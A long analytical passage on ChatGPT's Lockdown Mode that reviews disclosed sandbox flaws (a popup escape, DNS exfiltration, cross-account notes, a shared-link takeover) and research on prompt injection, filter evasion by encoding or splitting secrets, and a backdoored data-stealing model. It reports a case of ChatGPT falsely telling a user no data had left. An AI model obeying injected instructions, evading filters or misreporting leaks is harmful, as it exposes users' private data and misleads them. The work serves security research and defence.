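OpenAI's main argument for the labels is that some users are comfortable with the risks and should decide for themselves. This is convincing for the Codex screen, where a developer can see the warning beside the controls that reduce the danger and probably knows which sites her project needs. Willison thought it sensible to combine an allowlist with access that is off by default. Removing the feature would prevent useful, low-risk work, such as looking up public documentation for a program that contains no secrets.

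Consistent wording also helps, because someone who has learned what "Elevated Risk" means in Codex does not have to interpret a new phrase in ChatGPT's developer mode.

The argument is weaker for someone like the manager at the building firm. Suppose she is considering "Allow all actions" for her email app. She learns from the warning that this is riskier than approving each message, but she has no way to estimate how likely an attack is or how often the model would resist one. OpenAI knows more about both than she does. Without numbers, she may reasonably assume that a large company would not offer something truly dangerous in an ordinary menu.

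Willison has long doubted that users can handle this responsibility. When Atlas launched, Willison (2025) questioned whether average users had ever learned to avoid computer viruses. In *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user meetpateltech, he suggested that people would pay little attention to the feature's many warnings. He was also confident that most people experimenting with MCP did not fully understand prompt injection. These are an expert's opinions, and the browser study suggests he is too pessimistic about whether people pay attention to warnings. His point about understanding is stronger, because a person can read a warning carefully and still not know what an attacker could do with a connected mailbox.

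The Elevated Risk label has only one grade, so it covers both access to browser history, which Codex must request each time, and a mode with no sandbox and no approvals, which OpenAI marks "not recommended" in its documentation. OpenAI already separates high from medium risk when it advises administrators about apps. Similar grades on the labels would help ordinary users more, though they would make the design slightly more complex.

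The warranty exclusion strengthens the complaint that OpenAI is shifting responsibility. OpenAI designs the feature, sets the default and decides when to remove the label, while the customer accepts early-access terms and bears much of the loss if data leaks. Keeping dangerous features off by default partly answers this complaint, since someone has to turn them on. But that person may not be the one harmed. If the building firm's developer gives Codex unrestricted access in March, a colleague who adds the bid to the test file in May may never have seen the label.

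## Flaws that outside researchers found in ChatGPT's isolation

On 5 November 2026 Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point Software, disclosed a way to get data out of ChatGPT while Lockdown Mode was on. The group had already reported two other leaks that year, and the security firm Parameter had published another a week earlier. All four flaws were in the barriers that keep code, accounts and web pages apart, not in the model. Only the November flaw is known to have been tested against Lockdown Mode.

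| Flaw | Data exposed | Fixed | Made public | Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popups from HTML previews | Chat messages | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Researchers bypassed it |
| Hidden channel from the code environment | Messages, uploaded files and ChatGPT's conclusions | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 | No known test |
| Leak between accounts | Gmail data, in the demonstration | By early September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | No known test |
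| Account takeover through a shared link | Private chats anywhere in the account | 26 October 2026 | 28 October 2026 | No known test |

### The way around Lockdown Mode

When ChatGPT writes HTML (the language of web pages) in a code block, a preview can show it as a working page inside the chat. OpenAI added this feature in February 2026, the same month it announced Lockdown Mode.

An attacker may have influenced the code in a preview, so OpenAI ran it in a sandbox. *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026) explains that ChatGPT intercepted the preview's requests to outside sites and asked the user to approve them. It also required approval for popups, the new windows that a web page can open. But the sandbox's permissions still allowed popups and let them run outside the sandbox. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point found that a page could open a popup without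 triggering the approval step. Neither the preview's restrictions nor Lockdown Mode's applied to the new window.

In a browser, the victim had to click inside the preview for the attack to work, because browsers normally block popups that nobody asked for, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*. ChatGPT Classic, an older desktop app, did not require a click. Check Point built a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure with their own instructions and share. It sent the victim's messages to the researchers' server while the victim was talking to it. The title of The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) is accurate for this app but not for the website.

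Suppose the manager at the building firm had used the desktop app in August with Lockdown Mode on, and had opened a GPT that a stranger had built and advertised as a tool for comparing contracts. Once the $4.2 million figure appeared in the chat, the stranger could have received it. The manager would have seen no warning and would have had good reason to think Lockdown Mode protected her.

An attacker could also use the popup to deceive users, because it kept ChatGPT's icon and the attacker controlled its title and contents. Check Point could make it show a fake ChatGPT update, or sign the user out and present a false login page. People who have just turned on a stricter setting like Lockdown Mode may be more inclined to trust a window that seems to belong to it, although the mode has never been a defence against phishing.

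OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed the two popup permissions. Check Point repeated its test, and the technique no longer worked. According to TechRadar, OpenAI made the change on its servers, so users did not have to install anything.

Check Point described no real attack that used the flaw, and Duggan had no evidence of one. Duggan lists among the unknowns whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, how long it existed and how many people had Lockdown Mode on. Previews arrived in February, so the flaw lasted at most about seven months. Holders of personal accounts could not use Lockdown Mode until 4 June, so they relied on the flawed mode for at most fifteen weeks.

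### A hidden channel from the code environment

ChatGPT can write and run programs to analyse a user's files. It runs them in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said the container could not make direct requests to the internet, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that information could still get out indirectly.

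The container blocked ordinary connections, as OpenAI intended, but it could still look up domain names. A computer does this to turn a website's name into a numeric address before connecting. The query passes through a chain of servers that can end at one the domain's owner controls, so an attacker who owns the domain can learn something from the query itself, much as a website's owner can from the address of a requested page.

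The model operated on the assumption that the container could not send anything out, so it did not treat the leak as a transfer to refuse or to ask the user about. In one demonstration, Check Point built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name and described some symptoms. The researchers' server received the name together with ChatGPT's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently replied that it had not.

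The demonstration shows that an attacker can have the model read a document and send only the conclusion it draws, which is shorter than the full text and may be more valuable. For the manager's contract, that could be the price and a sentence about how far the firm would go in negotiations.

The researchers could also use the channel to send commands into the container and get the results back without going through the model or its safety checks.

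The attack started only when the victim used a malicious GPT or pasted in a malicious prompt. Check Point Research suggested that an attacker could advertise such a prompt as a productivity aid or a trick for unlocking paid features. People who expect such a trick may not be surprised by long stretches of text they cannot understand.

OpenAI told the researchers it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* reports no indication that anyone exploited the flaw.

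Lockdown Mode had then been available to organisations for one week. Check Point did not mention the mode in its report, and nobody is known to have tried the attack against it. OpenAI's documentation gives some reason to think the channel would have stayed open. The mode's listed restrictions do not include running code on user-uploaded files, and OpenAI names sandboxing among the protections that the mode builds on. If the sandbox leaks, the mode may have nothing else to stop the data.

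### A leak between accounts

OpenAI isolates different users' containers to prevent them from contacting each other. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, in which Bukhteyev showed that two containers could still exchange data.

Programs often need extra software packages, so OpenAI let containers fetch them from an internal store without giving the containers internet access. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could also attach notes to items in this store, and containers belonging to any other account could read those notes.

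An attacker could use the notes to give instructions and collect the results. Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, reports that the attack could begin with a shared conversation, a malicious prompt or a custom GPT. The victim's ChatGPT would then check the store while answering an ordinary question, follow the attacker's instructions and leave the stolen data there. In Check Point's demonstration, the victim's ChatGPT took email data from a connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's ChatGPT session within one turn, while the victim saw a normal answer.

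Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider" because it uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone it should not trust. The attack relied on both persuasion and a vulnerability, although TechRadar describes it as only persuasion. The attacker had to persuade the model and also needed a place where one customer's container could leave data for another's. OpenAI confirmed that it had taken that store out of service, which closed the route. TechRadar gives no date for this and mentions no attack on real users.

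Nobody is known to have tested Lockdown Mode against this leak either, and its design may not protect against it. Lockdown Mode limits requests that leave OpenAI's network, which helps only if the attacker is outside that network. In Bukhteyev's attack, the attacker was another ChatGPT customer, who received the data through a system that OpenAI ran.

The mode might still have reduced the damage. On a personal account, it limits live access to connected services, which could have kept the Gmail messages out of reach. It would not have removed a contract the manager had uploaded to the chat.

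### A shared link that took over accounts

On 18 October, a month after OpenAI fixed the popup flaw, Parameter reported another way out of the HTML preview. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were different vulnerabilities in the same component.

*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how Parameter's researchers combined two features that were harmless separately, the preview and an interactive graph. ChatGPT ran the preview under a different web address, which prevented its code from reading the ChatGPT page around it. But to draw the graph in the same conversation, ChatGPT had loaded a mathematics library into the main page, and this library accepted certain messages without checking who had sent them. The preview could use such a message to insert content into the main page, where the attacker's code could then run as though it were part of ChatGPT's own website.

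As a further defence, ChatGPT's pages could load scripts only from an allowlist of sites. YouTube was on the list, and the researchers found a way to make it return a script of their choosing. Tenable had used Bing's addresses against ChatGPT's link check, and in both cases OpenAI had approved a site that would pass along an outsider's material. Removing YouTube from the list would have stopped this version of the attack, but The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) notes that the preview could still have inserted content into the main page.

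The attacker only had to send someone a link to a shared conversation. In the most reliable version, the victim opened the link and clicked Preview once. In a later version the preview opened by itself, and Parameter reproduced this three times in a separate account. The code could then list the victim's conversations and read ones the victim had never shared. The researchers ran the test between separate accounts and sent a small part of a private chat to their own server. They reported no real-world use of the flaw.

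OpenAI reproduced the attack, raised the flaw to its most serious category and fixed it within eight days. It paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

No one has published an answer on whether Lockdown Mode would have helped against this attack. The attacker's code ran in the victim's browser with the victim's login and did not need ChatGPT to request anything. The attack falls outside the mode's stated purpose because it did not depend on a model following a hidden instruction while handling private data. The code could reach old conversations as well as the current one. If the manager had discussed her bid in Lockdown Mode in July and kept the chat, a link she opened in October might have exposed that chat.

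Goyal also says an attacker could make changes to the account. Personal users turn Lockdown Mode on and off in their account settings, so the code might have been able to turn it off. The researchers do not report trying this.

### Routes missing from the list

Brinsa points out that HTML previews are not on OpenAI's published list of restrictions. He argues that customers who give up useful features for safety are entitled to have the application protect their data wherever it can travel. This is a fair demand, since customers can see which features are gone but have no practical way to check for other routes their data could take.

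It is less certain that OpenAI forgot about previews. Willison thinks that HTML previews are the latest version of what OpenAI used to call Canvas, and Canvas networking is on the list. If he is right, OpenAI may have meant the restriction to cover previews but failed to enforce it. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, told The Hacker News that the weakness was in "another application feature", which fits Brinsa's reading better. OpenAI would need to add previews to the list if it had left them out, but would need better testing if the restriction already covered them and didn't work.

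In either case, blocking a list of features protects only against the routes on the list. OpenAI's list did not include domain name lookups, notes in a package store or messages to a mathematics library, and a list for ordinary users is unlikely to. New features also keep adding routes, and Dots may already have added one.

An alternative is to block everything by default and permit only what someone has checked, so that new features start out blocked. This approach can still fail. OpenAI designed the code container to have no direct internet access but left name lookups working, and the allowlist for scripts included a site that the researchers could misuse. OpenAI already gives administrators this option for apps, where new actions can stay off until someone reviews them. If Lockdown Mode treated OpenAI's own new features the same way, HTML previews would have been unavailable until someone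 had tested them with the mode on. OpenAI has not said whether it applies this rule to its own features.

There are good reasons not to read too much into these four flaws. They were software errors, and OpenAI fixed all of them. After OpenAI removed the popup permissions, an attacker could not regain them by rewording an instruction, whereas rewording might get past a filter or a trained refusal. None of the four attacks broke cached browsing or re-enabled Deep Research while the mode was on. The bypass came from an error in ordinary code, not in an AI system's judgement, so it does not refute the reason Willison gave in June for welcoming the mode, though it does show that ordinary code can fail just as completely.

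The fixes are weak evidence of how many flaws remain. Two research teams disclosed four flaws in about seven months, two of them in the same preview feature. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers designed their demonstrations so that the victim would notice nothing, and a competent attacker would do the same.

Most of this evidence comes from Check Point, whose products include security for businesses that use AI. After the code-execution flaw, the company told readers that AI companies "are not, by default, security first organizations" and urged them to seek outside advisers. This commercial interest probably explains some of the emphasis on the attack that required no click, which worked only in one desktop app. But it is not a good reason to doubt the flaws, because OpenAI acknowledged them and changed its systems in response.

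Duggan advises organisations to record Lockdown Mode as a reduction in risk, not a guarantee, which is also how OpenAI describes it. He adds that people should be careful with custom GPTs from unknown authors and should not assume a shared ChatGPT conversation is safe. This advice also applies in Lockdown Mode, because the mode leaves conversation sharing unchanged and its published restrictions do not mention custom GPTs. Each of the four attacks could start from a shared conversation or a custom GPT.

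## How network limits compare with model training and filters

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much Lockdown Mode reduces data theft. Researchers could test this directly by running the same attacks on the same accounts with the mode on and off, and counting how often private data reached the attacker. Check Point's bypass showed that the mode could fail, but not how often.

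The evidence for cutting connections is therefore indirect. Three 2026 papers describe attacks on agents that the researchers set up themselves, and AI developers report how often their own models follow hidden instructions. These results allow a comparison of network limits with the two main alternatives, which are training the model to resist hidden instructions and filtering what it reads or sends.

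### Making the model more resistant

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a direct comparison. The researchers, who work at eBay, built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, and the model could see a made-up secret. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

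The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs (88%) with pages containing hidden instructions. It never did so in 120 runs with ordinary pages, so the hidden instructions were responsible. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary the user received looked harmless.

The researchers then ran one simple version of the attack 30 times with each of several defences. With no defence, the secret leaked every time. A standing instruction never to obey web content cut the leaks to 20, while marking the page's text as untrusted data made no difference on its own. The two together still let 17 attacks through. An allowlist of permitted sites stopped all 30, even though the model tried to send the secret every time.

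This result illustrates the case for Lockdown Mode, because the attacker fooled the model completely and still got nothing. But the result was close to guaranteed, since the researchers chose an attacker's address that was not on the allowlist. The test confirmed that the software enforced its rule, but it did not measure how often an attacker could get data out through a permitted site, as Tenable did through Bing. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that redirects and compromised sites could defeat an allowlist, a problem that cached browsing avoids.

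Training might work better than written instructions, but in one test it did not stop every disguised attack. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested SecAlign, a published method of training a model to ignore commands in text marked as untrusted. They used Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. To check that the method worked, they first tried a crude injection, which the ordinary version obeyed in 20 of 20 trials and the SecAlign version obeyed in none. When they disguised the request as a routine part of the task, the SecAlign version leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials.

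| Defence | Leaks in the test by Lan and colleagues | Leaks in the test by Rahman and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21.2% |
| Instruction not to obey web content | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Marking or separating outside text | 100% | 38.8% |
| SecAlign training | Not tested | 32.5% |
| Allowlist of destinations | 0% | 0% |
| Keeping the secret from the part that reads the page | Not tested | 0% |

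The second column is only weak evidence that SecAlign made the model worse, because each figure comes from a single run, and one of Rahman and Kim's other results changed by 8 percentage points when they repeated it with identical settings. The gap between these three figures and zero is much more reliable than their order.

### Why small changes in wording matter

In their main experiment, Rahman and Kim tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and four small models from other developers. They gave each model a made-up secret and allowed it to send the secret to only one trusted site. They first tried ten kinds of plainly worded injection, with 20 trials of each. GPT-4o never leaked the secret in its 200 trials, while GPT-4o mini leaked it in 10% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5%.

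They then reworded the request so that sending the secret looked like an ordinary technical step, or so that the attacker's site looked like the trusted one. Obeying the request had the same effect as before, but GPT-4o now leaked the secret in 64 of 160 trials. Two of the eight versions worked every time. Rewording greatly increased leaks in five of the six models, while Mistral 7B leaked at about the same rate either way.

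GPT-4o seems to have ignored the plain injections because they looked out of place, and followed the reworded ones because they read like part of its job. The new wording probably didn't overcome a refusal, because the rule telling GPT-4o to keep the secret confidential had little effect. When the researchers removed that rule, GPT-4o still ignored every plain injection, and leaks from the reworded ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which could be chance. This fits David C's point that a language model has no inherent boundary between instructions and data.

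The defender's wording matters just as much. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to pass on the secret "in any form" and listed examples, it leaked the secret in none of 120 trials. When they removed "in any form" but kept the examples, it leaked the secret in 39 of 80 trials. A company that had tested only the first version could easily believe it had solved the problem.

Successful attacks were not always easy to write. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 disguises from scratch and expected some to work, but got no leaks in 130 trials. When they changed one detail of a page that already worked, some variants succeeded, the best in 60% of trials. An attacker who obtains one working page can therefore adapt it with little effort.

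### What filters can and cannot catch

A filter can check what the model reads or what it sends. Rahman and Kim tested the first kind by having GPT-4o mini look only for pages that contained an instruction to pass on a secret. It caught all 80 disguised attacks and flagged no clean pages, a far better result than OpenAI's low opinion of AI firewalls would suggest. However, the researchers had told the filter exactly which behaviour to look for, and they call its perfect score an upper bound.

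In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) studied a data theft attack that doesn't depend on hostile text. The attacker secretly trains a model to steal data and publishes it as a specialist assistant, for example for people caring for a relative with dementia. A user downloads the model and connects it to a search tool and a store of personal details. When a question contains certain ordinary words from the field, the model retrieves those details and sends them to the attacker's server, hidden in what looks like a search request.

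The researchers built such models from three open ones with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. More than 94% of questions containing the chosen words triggered the hidden behaviour. With combinations of two or more words, at most 0.3% of unrelated questions triggered it by mistake. The altered models scored less than 1% lower on a standard test of conversation, so a user would have little reason to suspect them.

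Zhang and Pei then added two widely available filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, to check the text that searches returned. When the attacker's server returned only relevant information, about 99% of its replies passed. When it also openly asked the user for more personal details, 40% passed one filter and 27% passed the other. After a second model rewrote those requests as factual statements that hinted at the missing details, the pass rates rose to 87% and 81%.

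The filters caught many of the blunt replies, but the first batch of data had already left in the search request, which neither filter inspected. Zhang and Pei recommend limits on outgoing requests but did not test any. They also calculate that the attacker could collect nearly eight of ten personal details over five exchanges if the user cooperates fully. The estimate falls to fewer than three if there is an even chance at each exchange that the conversation stops being useful to the attacker.

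A filter on outgoing requests can only block a secret it recognises. Rahman and Kim wrote one that searched for the secret's exact text. When the attack used the hidden instruction to make GPT-4o encode the secret, the filter reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50%. After they improved the filter to reverse those encodings, it stopped all of those attacks. They then tried three new encodings, and one got past the improved filter every time.

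Outgoing filters did better in Lan and colleagues' test. One checked for words such as "password" and another for random-looking text, and neither let a leak through in 30 runs. At face value, these results match the allowlist's, so the paper does not prove that only network limits work. But the second filter's result is odd, because the model never tried to send the secret with that filter in place, although it had tried every time without a defence. A filter that checks finished requests should not change what the model attempts unless someone tells the model about the filter, and the paper does not describe anyone doing so.

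An attacker can also split a secret into pieces that look harmless separately. When Lan and colleagues had the agent send a secret in four fragments, it contacted the server in about 77% of runs, compared with 99% when it sent the secret whole. Their figures for how much information these split attacks leaked are unreliable, because they report fewer leaks within the first three requests than within the first one, which is impossible under their own definition.

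The building firm's $4.2 million bid would be particularly hard for an outgoing filter to detect, because the secret is two digits long and contains no telltale words, and firms routinely send numbers to other people.

### How far the experiments apply to ChatGPT

The models are the most obvious problem. The first two papers tested models from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o is several generations behind the models that ChatGPT uses now. Most of the others are small enough to run on a good home computer. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models might be easier to exploit because they follow instructions more reliably. Rahman and Kim's results suggest the opposite, since their largest model resisted plain injections best. But their results on reworded injections show how misleading resistance to plain ones can be.

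The test agents were also much simpler than ChatGPT. Rahman and Kim's agent could take only one action, and its tools recorded what the model tried to send without sending it. Lan and colleagues ran everything on local machines, placed the secret directly in front of the model and gave it few instructions, which they admit favoured the attacker. Zhang and Pei's attack requires someone to install a tampered model, which ChatGPT users cannot do.

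Rahman and Kim tested some of their pages on ChatGPT itself. They put a made-up secret in a conversation, asked for summaries of the pages and got no leaks in 48 valid trials. With that few trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 7%. The same disguises had worked on GPT-4o up to 100% of the time. Something in the product evidently made a difference, but the researchers could not tell whether it was a newer model, a filter or stricter instructions.

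In the test, a leak counted only if the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply. The test did not measure whether a network request could send the secret out, which Lockdown Mode is meant to prevent. The test is still a useful warning against applying results from test agents to the finished product.

### How often current models follow hidden instructions

Developers publish more recent figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI system it trained to find successful attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

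| Model | Date of result | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August 2026 | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 4.20% |

The August figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the September figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The October results are also OpenAI's, as reported by 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. OpenAI gives the GPT-6 results as the share of attacks that failed. They are converted here to the share that succeeded, so Astra's 99.79% becomes 0.21%.

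About one-eighteenth as many attacks succeeded against Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. But in October, ChatGPT's paid plans used GPT-6 Sol and its free plan used GPT-6 Luna, which failed roughly fourteen and twenty times as often as Astra. Users who read only about OpenAI's best model could therefore misjudge their own protection. The figures for the two Luna models suggest that the newer one did worse, but OpenAI revises its tests, so the August and October results may not be comparable.

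These percentages measure how often attacks designed to be difficult succeeded, not the chance that a given user will lose data. ChatGPT has other protections, such as Safe Url, that may stop a leak after the model has followed an attacker's instruction. But the percentages could be too optimistic because OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra as well as to test it, so the model may be better prepared for GPT-Red's style of attack than for other attackers' methods.

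A test by the outside company Gray Swan is more informative on that point. It used 1,810 attacks covering coding, computer use and other tools, and allowed up to 15 attempts at each scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This confirms a large improvement, but 8.5% is still high for someone whose mailbox contains trade secrets. OpenAI replaced these models with a newer generation in November and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so Astra's results no longer describe its latest models.

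VentureBeat reported, from Anthropic's May system card, that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without additional safeguards and in 0.5% with them. Anthropic has released stronger models since. The difference is a good argument for safeguards around a model, including ones that are not network limits.

OpenAI also tested for data leaks in simulated workplaces, where confusing instructions and complicated permissions could lead a model to do something the user did not intend. Even with a policy on when to ask for approval, Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.5% of cases, about half the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. Training against prompt injection would not necessarily prevent such mistakes. Lockdown Mode would block some of these leaks, but not those in messages sent through an allowed app.

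### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but sending another email costs an attacker almost nothing. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is

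1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With Astra's rate of 0.21%, that chance is about 19% after 100 attempts and 88% after 1,000. With GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, it is about 95% after 100 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. If one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it a hundred times still has only a 1% chance of success. To reach 63%, he would have to choose a wording at random each time.

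In Anthropic's tests, the formula overstated the danger. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, at least one success in 200 would have been practically certain. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes.

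The formula can also understate the danger, because a sensible attacker tries something different after a failure. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one disguise, which worked on GPT-4o 52% of the time on average. Three independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 89% of the time, but three different versions did so about 96% of the time. A real attacker could do even better by learning from each failure, although the developer can also learn from the attacks it detects and retrain the model.

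An attacker who does not care whose data he steals can send the same email to many people. At a success rate of 0.21%, an attack on 10,000 mailboxes would fool the model in 21 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. This figure is only an illustration, since an ordinary criminal's email would probably be less effective than GPT-Red's attacks.

Willison (2026) accepts that training has made these attacks much harder. In June he discussed a challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to get a secret out of an assistant that used Claude Opus 4.6. If those attempts had been independent, we could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 0.05%. But they provide little evidence about kinds of attack that nobody in the challenge thought of, and Willison still advises against using such a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

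Repeating a request doesn't help an attacker if software always blocks it. But if the software has a flaw, an attack may work nearly every time until someone fixes the flaw, as the popup bypass of Lockdown Mode did. Network controls therefore tend to work completely or fail completely, while a model fails occasionally over many attempts, which is a good reason to use both.

### CaMeL, a design that keeps more functions

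Lockdown Mode disables a feature whether or not the user's data is at risk. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a design meant to allow safe uses and block only dangerous ones. CaMeL divides the work between two models, and ordinary software controls what passes between them.

Suppose the building firm's manager asks an assistant to compare her contract with the one on a web page and email the result to a colleague. The work would go as follows:

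1. A planning model reads only her request and writes a short program: open the contract, fetch the page, compare them, and email the comparison to the colleague.
2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the contract and the page and produces the comparison.
3. The software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to see it. Anything made from that data inherits the labels.
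4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. If the rules do not allow the recipient to see the data, it blocks the action or asks the manager.

The instruction hidden in the page reaches only the second model. It can distort the comparison, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the page. If it causes the second model to supply a stranger's email address, the label will show that the address came from the web, and a suitable rule can stop the message. The bid keeps its label even if the second model encodes it, so the software does not have to recognise it in any particular form.

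This could help with apps, where Lockdown Mode is weakest. In the earlier Slack example, CaMeL could permit the progress note but block the bid if the labels showed who was in the channel and who was allowed to see the bid. Someone would still have to write those rules and keep the permissions correct.

CaMeL also makes the assistant somewhat less useful. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, the assistant completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL works least well when the next step depends on something the assistant hasn't read yet. If the manager says "do whatever the architect asks in his latest email", the planning model cannot write a useful program without seeing the email, but seeing it would expose the model to any instruction hidden there.

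Rahman and Kim later tested a simplified version of CaMeL on Llama 3.1 8B, with separate planning and reading models but without the full system of labels. They reported no leaks in 210 attacks, although they mention one slip by the planner elsewhere in the paper. With clean pages, their agent produced a good summary in nine of ten runs. This is a very small sample, and the researchers warn that summarizing is an easy case because the plan does not depend on the page. They add that the full CaMeL loses considerably more performance on tasks where the plan does depend on it.

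No comparable figure exists for Lockdown Mode, so we can't say which design hinders users more, and the answer would depend heavily on the work. CaMeL could let the manager check a supplier's live website, which Lockdown Mode cannot, but the choice of page could reveal information, as in the example of the hundred blog posts. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that information can leak through such patterns despite the labels. Lockdown Mode is cruder, but it gives an attacker fewer patterns to observe during web browsing.
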